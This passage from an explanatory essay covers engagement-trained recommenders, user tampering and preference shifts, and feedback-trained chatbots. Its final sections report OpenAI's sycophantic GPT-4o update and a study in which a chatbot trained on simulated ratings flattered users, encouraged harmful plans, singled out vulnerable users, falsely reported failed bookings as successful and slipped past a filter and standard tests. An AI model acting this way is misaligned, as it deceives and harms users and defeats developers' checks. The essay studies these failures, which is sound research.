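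The last row of the table is the most relevant to the reward. Across all tweets, people liked the ranked selection slightly better than the chronological one. For political tweets, they liked the ranked selection less, even though Twitter's ranking had picked those tweets for their predicted engagement. If hostility draws replies, a ranking that predicts replies more accurately will pick more hostile tweets.

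GPT-4's labels for the same tweets gave a similar picture of their tone and partisanship, so the main results do not depend only on readers' impressions. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) also found that the ranking favoured emotional tweets and those that drew engagement, with an 88% reduction in exposure for tweets that nobody liked. Part of that figure may be circular, because the audit counted likes weeks later and a tweet that few people see has little chance of getting any.

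Milli and colleagues' sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and each person judged about 20 tweets in a survey instead of scrolling past them. The audit also measured people's reactions immediately after they read the tweets. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which Milli and colleagues discuss, found no significant effect of the ranking on political hostility over periods of up to three months.

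### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues used the survey answers to simulate an alternative feed. They scored each person's roughly 20 tweets in the study 1, 0 or −1 according to whether the person wanted to see tweets like it, then kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's ranked feed, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets.

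The improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. Readers' opinions of the two sides did not differ significantly from those after the engagement-based feed. A platform that showed people only the political tweets they asked for might therefore make their feeds more pleasant and more one-sided.

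The small pool of tweets may exaggerate this drawback. Half of the candidates came from the engagement-based ranking, so the pool may have contained few civil tweets from the other side. The result may also be specific to politics. Milli and colleagues cite research on Facebook in which ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group, while ranking by stated preference reduced this tendency.

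The survey had only three possible answers, so many tweets had equal scores. When the researchers made a small change to the rule, breaking these ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side. But someone has to decide that hostility counts against a tweet, and that decision no longer comes from the user's answers.

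Stated preferences are imperfect evidence too. People may say what they think sounds responsible, and their answers may predict little about what they later do. Platforms also have reason to resist any change that reduces the time people spend, because they earn money from advertising. Milli and colleagues mention one encouraging experiment on Twitter, in which moving hostile posts down the feed did not reduce likes and shares.

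### X's feed after 2023

X has since replaced the system that Milli and colleagues audited. It released the code for the new feed on January 20, 2026, as PPC Land reports. According to documentation from xAI, which develops the Grok language model, the feed now uses a single network derived from Grok and no longer uses any hand-designed inputs. It still ranks posts by a weighted combination of the network's predicted probabilities for each kind of engagement. The target is therefore the same kind as before, though the effect sizes from 2023 may no longer apply.

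A later audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), also used feeds from before this change. In September and October 2024, the researchers collected the feeds of 715 American users, selected to match the population in ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring for others and protecting nature, instead of answering questions about single posts. A language model labelled the values that each post expressed. The researchers then compared how each person ranked the values with how often posts from followed accounts expressed them, and with how much X's ranking promoted posts that did.

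A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. People's own values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that the ranking promoted. So people had chosen accounts that roughly suited them, and the ranking favoured the posts that suited them less. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

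Epstein and colleagues suspect that the ranking's heavy weight on replies is the cause. The posts that people liked or reposted matched their own values fairly well (correlations between 0.22 and 0.41), but the posts they replied to did not (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). If someone replies mainly to object, a ranking that weights replies heavily will show them more posts to object to, and each new reply will strengthen the pattern.

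The evidence for this explanation is thin. The analysis of people's own reactions uses 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 participants. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the mechanism causally. X could test it by lowering the weight on replies for a random group of users and measuring which posts they see.

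## When recommendations change the person who gives the feedback

A recommender's users keep coming back, and what they saw last month may have changed how they react today. Epstein and colleagues suspect that X's ranking keeps showing people posts they want to argue with. If so, those people may in time become more argumentative. InstructGPT's finished policy could not affect the judgments of the contractors who ranked its answers, because they left when the labelling was done.

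This matters most when a policy trains on feedback over a long period. OneRec's rewards score one viewing at a time, but reinforcement learning can also maximize the sum of a user's reactions over many visits. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) reports that platforms increasingly use it this way. Any effect of today's item on tomorrow's reactions then counts towards the reward. Some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, because the platform has more videos for them or because people with strong tastes engage more. A policy can therefore earn more reward by moving users towards those tastes, which is called an induced preference shift.

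### A two-day example

Suppose a user prefers documentaries to celebrity gossip. A documentary gets 6 points of engagement and a gossip video gets 3. One day of gossip gives the user a taste for it, and from then on a gossip video gets 10 points and a documentary gets 2. The table compares two ways of filling two days. The last two columns show the value of both days according to a single taste, either the one the user started with or the one they ended with.

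| Shown on both days | Day 1 | Day 2 | Total earned | By the starting taste | By the final taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Gossip | 3 | 10 | 13 | 6 | 20 |

Showing one of each earns 9 points if the documentary comes first and 5 if the gossip does, which is less than showing the same kind on both days. A policy trained on each day's reward alone shows documentaries, so the user's taste never changes. A policy trained on the two-day total shows gossip, because gossip earns 3 points less than a documentary on the first day but 4 more on the second. Each further day of gossip adds another 4. Nobody has to program the policy to change people, and the policy needs no concept of taste. It only has to learn that showing gossip early is followed by high engagement later.

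### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define this behaviour with a causal diagram, which contains the path

recommendation → user's opinions → later reactions → reward

User tampering is learnable if the recommender can affect the user's opinions and can raise its expected reward by doing so. A trained policy exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect later opinions. The two-day policy meets this definition because, without that effect, the same training would have produced a policy that shows documentaries.

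Researchers had already proposed remedies for reward tampering, in which a policy alters the function that calculates its own reward. In a recommender, that function stays the same (a click is always worth one point), but how often the user clicks changes. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most of the remedies therefore don't transfer. These remedies require that nothing the policy observes reveals the user's hidden opinions, but clicks do reveal them, and a recommender can't learn without clicks. One remedy that could work in principle is to model the user's tastes first, then reward the policy for the engagement that this model predicts. But someone who later became interested in politics for their own reasons would keep getting recommendations based on their old tastes.

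They tested the idea on simulated users who were shown 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on an article from either of the other sources. They assumed that showing partisan users an article from the other side raised their chance of clicking on their own side's articles, up to a limit of 75%. This assumption is a simplified version of research findings that exposure to opposing views sometimes increased polarization.

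The researchers trained the policy with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the total future reward of each possible action. With a left-wing user, the policy used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify the user's leaning. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked, and showed left-wing ones in the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With centrists, whose tastes it could not change, it mostly recommended what they already liked.

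A rough calculation shows why this increases total clicks. If seven right-wing articles were enough to raise the left-wing user's click rate from 40% to 75%, showing them would lose about 2.1 clicks, and the next 15 left-wing articles would gain about 5.3.

However, a much simpler policy, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training produced a policy that tampers with users even though a safer one was nearly as good. But the simpler policy also polarized users a little, because about three of its ten random articles would come from the opposing side. The simulation shows that a learning algorithm will find such an effect if it exists and increases reward, but it provides no evidence that real readers respond this way.

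### Predicting the shift before deployment

Carroll and colleagues propose that platforms estimate how a new recommender would change people before anyone uses it. They train a network on records of what users saw and chose. The network estimates each user's current tastes, and an assumed rule turns those tastes into the probability of choosing each item. Training adjusts the estimates until the predicted choices match the recorded ones. To test a new recommender, the researchers let it pick items, have the network predict the user's choice, add that choice to the history, and repeat.

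The next problem is deciding which changes are bad. Their solution is to name some changes that are probably harmless and to measure how far a policy departs from them:

shift = engagement under the user's actual tastes − engagement with the same items under "safe" tastes

In the two-day example, if the starting taste is the safe one, gossip gives a shift of 13 − 6 = 7 and documentaries give 0. The researchers also use a second safe standard, the tastes that people would develop if a recommender showed them random items, to approximate how tastes would change without a recommender.

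They tested the method on simulated users who all started with similar tastes. The users' tastes drifted towards those the users expected the recommender to satisfy. Users with certain tastes also chose more predictably, which made them more profitable, so recommenders in the simulation had an incentive to shift users towards those tastes. The table shows each recommender's total engagement over a session, measured by users' actual tastes and by the two safe standards. The penalized versions were trained on the sum of all three measures.

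| Recommender | Actual tastes | Starting tastes | Tastes under random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans for the long term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step ahead, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long term, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Long-term planning raised engagement by 31%, but judged by their initial tastes, users got nothing of value from what they chose. The penalty reversed this, as expected, because the policy was trained on the same measures. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it is almost 30% compared with the unpenalized long-term policy. To use the penalty, a platform that earns money from engagement would have to give up the entire gain from long-term planning.

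These figures come from the simulated users' true tastes, which no platform can observe. Using the network's estimates instead gave the unpenalized long-term policy too high a combined score, 8.91 against a true 6.33, but still ranked it below the penalized one. A platform could therefore use the method to detect a harmful policy even if it misjudged the size of the harm. The method still relies on the assumed rule that links tastes to choices, and on the assumption that how people change when shown random items is a good guide to what is harmless.

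### Which version of the person should judge?

Two days of gossip are half as good as two days of documentaries by the user's starting taste, but much better by the user's final taste. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines this disagreement. It adds a variable θ to the usual formal description of a task, which has states, actions and rewards. θ represents the person's cognitive state, including preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates events. The reward function depends on θ, and it is influenceable if the policy's actions can change θ.

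A policy influences the person if θ develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. A training objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best under it influences the person. The situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. The two-day example is normatively ambiguous because documentaries are best under one taste and gossip under the other.

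Shortening the planning period rules out changes that would take longer than that period to happen or to produce a benefit, but it doesn't reliably remove the incentive. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately and reduces users' trust in the platform later, so only a policy with a longer planning period has an incentive to avoid it. That was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer planning periods.

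Carroll and colleagues then compare eight answers to the question of who should judge.

| Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards moving people towards tastes that earn more |
| The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections, so influence pays even more |
| The person's at the start | Can hold people to views they would have outgrown |
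| That of the person they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people do better than that |
| The person's at each moment, with influence forbidden | May leave doing nothing as the only option |
| The person's now, looking one step ahead | Allows clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| That of one chosen version, such as a better-informed self | Somebody has to choose the version |
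| Every version's: none may be worse off than without the system | Often leaves doing nothing as the only option |

They consider recommenders trained by reinforcement learning closest to the first answer. The standard training of language models resembles the second, because raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

Relying on the person's starting preferences can also go wrong. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, however unhappy he is.

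The rewards alone cannot show whether a change is manipulation. If the two-day example used opera instead of gossip, the rewards could be the same, but most people would call the change an education, because many people dislike opera at first and later love it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no general definition of the best policy when preferences change. Their small, invented examples prove that each answer can fail, but don't show how often it would. The researchers think a system with acceptable compromises may still be possible, because people help friends whose preferences are changing without having a theory of how to do it.

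### What experiments on real feeds have found

Evidence from real platforms shows user tampering only if it supports three claims: the ranking changes what people see, what they see changes their attitudes, and training rewarded the ranking for changing those attitudes. The first claim is well established, for example by Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter.

The second has mixed support. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. In results published in 2023, the switch substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their engagement, but had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an experiment could miss a lasting effect. If a ranked feed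 changes people when they first use it and the change persists, turning the ranking off years later won't reveal it.

They therefore tested switching in both directions. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, about a quarter had already been using the chronological feed. The table shows, in percentage points, how being assigned to the other feed changed people's answers compared with staying on the same one.

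| Answer after seven weeks | Ranking turned on | Ranking turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gives priority to issues Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |

Only the changes in the first column are statistically significant. Across all questions about policy and current events, turning the ranking on moved answers 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to take somebody from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Neither switch had a significant effect on which party people identified with or how they felt about the two parties. The University of St. Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues shift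 more easily than political identities, which may take longer than a few weeks to change.

Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason for the difference between the two columns. The ranked feed promoted conservative posts, and people who switched to it began following conservative activists. They kept following those accounts after the ranking was turned off, so the activists' posts still appeared in their chronological feed. This explanation also fits Meta's results.

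The two columns describe different people, though. Those who had chosen the chronological feed before the study had rejected X's default and may react to the ranking differently from everyone else. The data on followed accounts also cover fewer than half of the participants. About 15% of participants said they had not kept to their assigned feed most of the time, which probably makes the measured effects too small. The results apply to the feed of 2023, which X has since replaced.

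Gauthier and colleagues discuss another experiment on X, in which a browser extension moved posts with anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party up or down the feed. This affected how people felt about the two parties. The result strengthens the case that exposure can change attitudes, but the experimenters chose the order of the posts, so it provides little evidence about what X's own training rewards.

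None of these experiments tests the third claim. X's ranking predicted reactions to individual posts, and it could have made people more conservative because conservative posts drew more replies, even if the change in their opinions did nothing to increase engagement. Engagement and conservative opinions both rose, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. A platform could test the claim by randomly assigning users to two rankers trained on the same data, one rewarded only for immediate reactions and the other also for reactions over the following weeks. If the second ranker moved people further towards tastes that produce more engagement, that would be good evidence of user tampering.

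### Chatbots trained on their users' reactions

Developers can also train a chatbot on its users' reactions, which cost nothing to collect. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the GPT-4o update OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

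The usual checks did not stop the release. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI did not test for sycophancy before release and gave more weight to the users' approval. It completed the release on Friday, April 25. The problem was clear by Sunday, and on Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Asking users whether they liked the update could hardly have revealed the fault, because training had made the model more likeable by making it sycophantic. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over behaviour problems even when automated tests and user trials look good.

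This account doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because the update changed several things at once. It also doesn't show that the chatbot changed its users' preferences, since they may have liked flattery from the start. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the problem, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. That should help with advice that people later regret, as it does with clickbait. But rewarding long-term satisfaction also gives a policy more time to change what satisfies people and be rewarded for it.

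Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied more extreme behaviour with simulated users. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with ordinary safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. The training method, a relative of DPO, learns from single answers marked good or bad rather than from pairs. After each round, the researchers collected ratings of the new version and trained it again.

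Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned harmful ways to please users. It encouraged those who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and agreed with extreme political views. It also claimed that bookings had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, which users could not see. In a fourth setting, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the simulation gave them a good experience if they did, which raised their later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks. This setting is the closest to user tampering, because the chatbot gets higher ratings by changing what the user does next, but Williams and colleagues call it unrealistic.

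In a follow-up experiment, only some users in the therapy-like conversations rewarded harmful encouragement. Descriptions of these users hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others came across as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Paid annotators are harder to exploit like this because the model usually gets no information about who will judge its answer. A recommender's main input, however, is each user's history.

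Filling up to 75% of the training data with standard safety examples did little to reduce the harm. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But the chatbot that had lied about failed bookings instead learned to talk users out of the trip, which the filter was less likely to catch.

The study used only simulated users, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made them reward bad behaviour. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, and attempts with up to ten turns were too unstable to show more harm, so the study offers little evidence about slow changes in a person. It does show that a model can learn to find and exploit a small group of users whose feedback is unreliable. Other models of up to 27 billion parameters gave similar results, so this is probably not a quirk of Llama. It is unknown how many real users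 would give such feedback.

If a chatbot behaves harmfully only towards 2% of users, average scores will hardly reveal the problem. A random sample of 100 conversations would have a 13% chance of including none of these users. In the experiment with this proportion, the chatbot scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, presumably because the test questions lacked the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues conclude that testing for the behaviour requires conversations like those used in training, which usually only the developer has.
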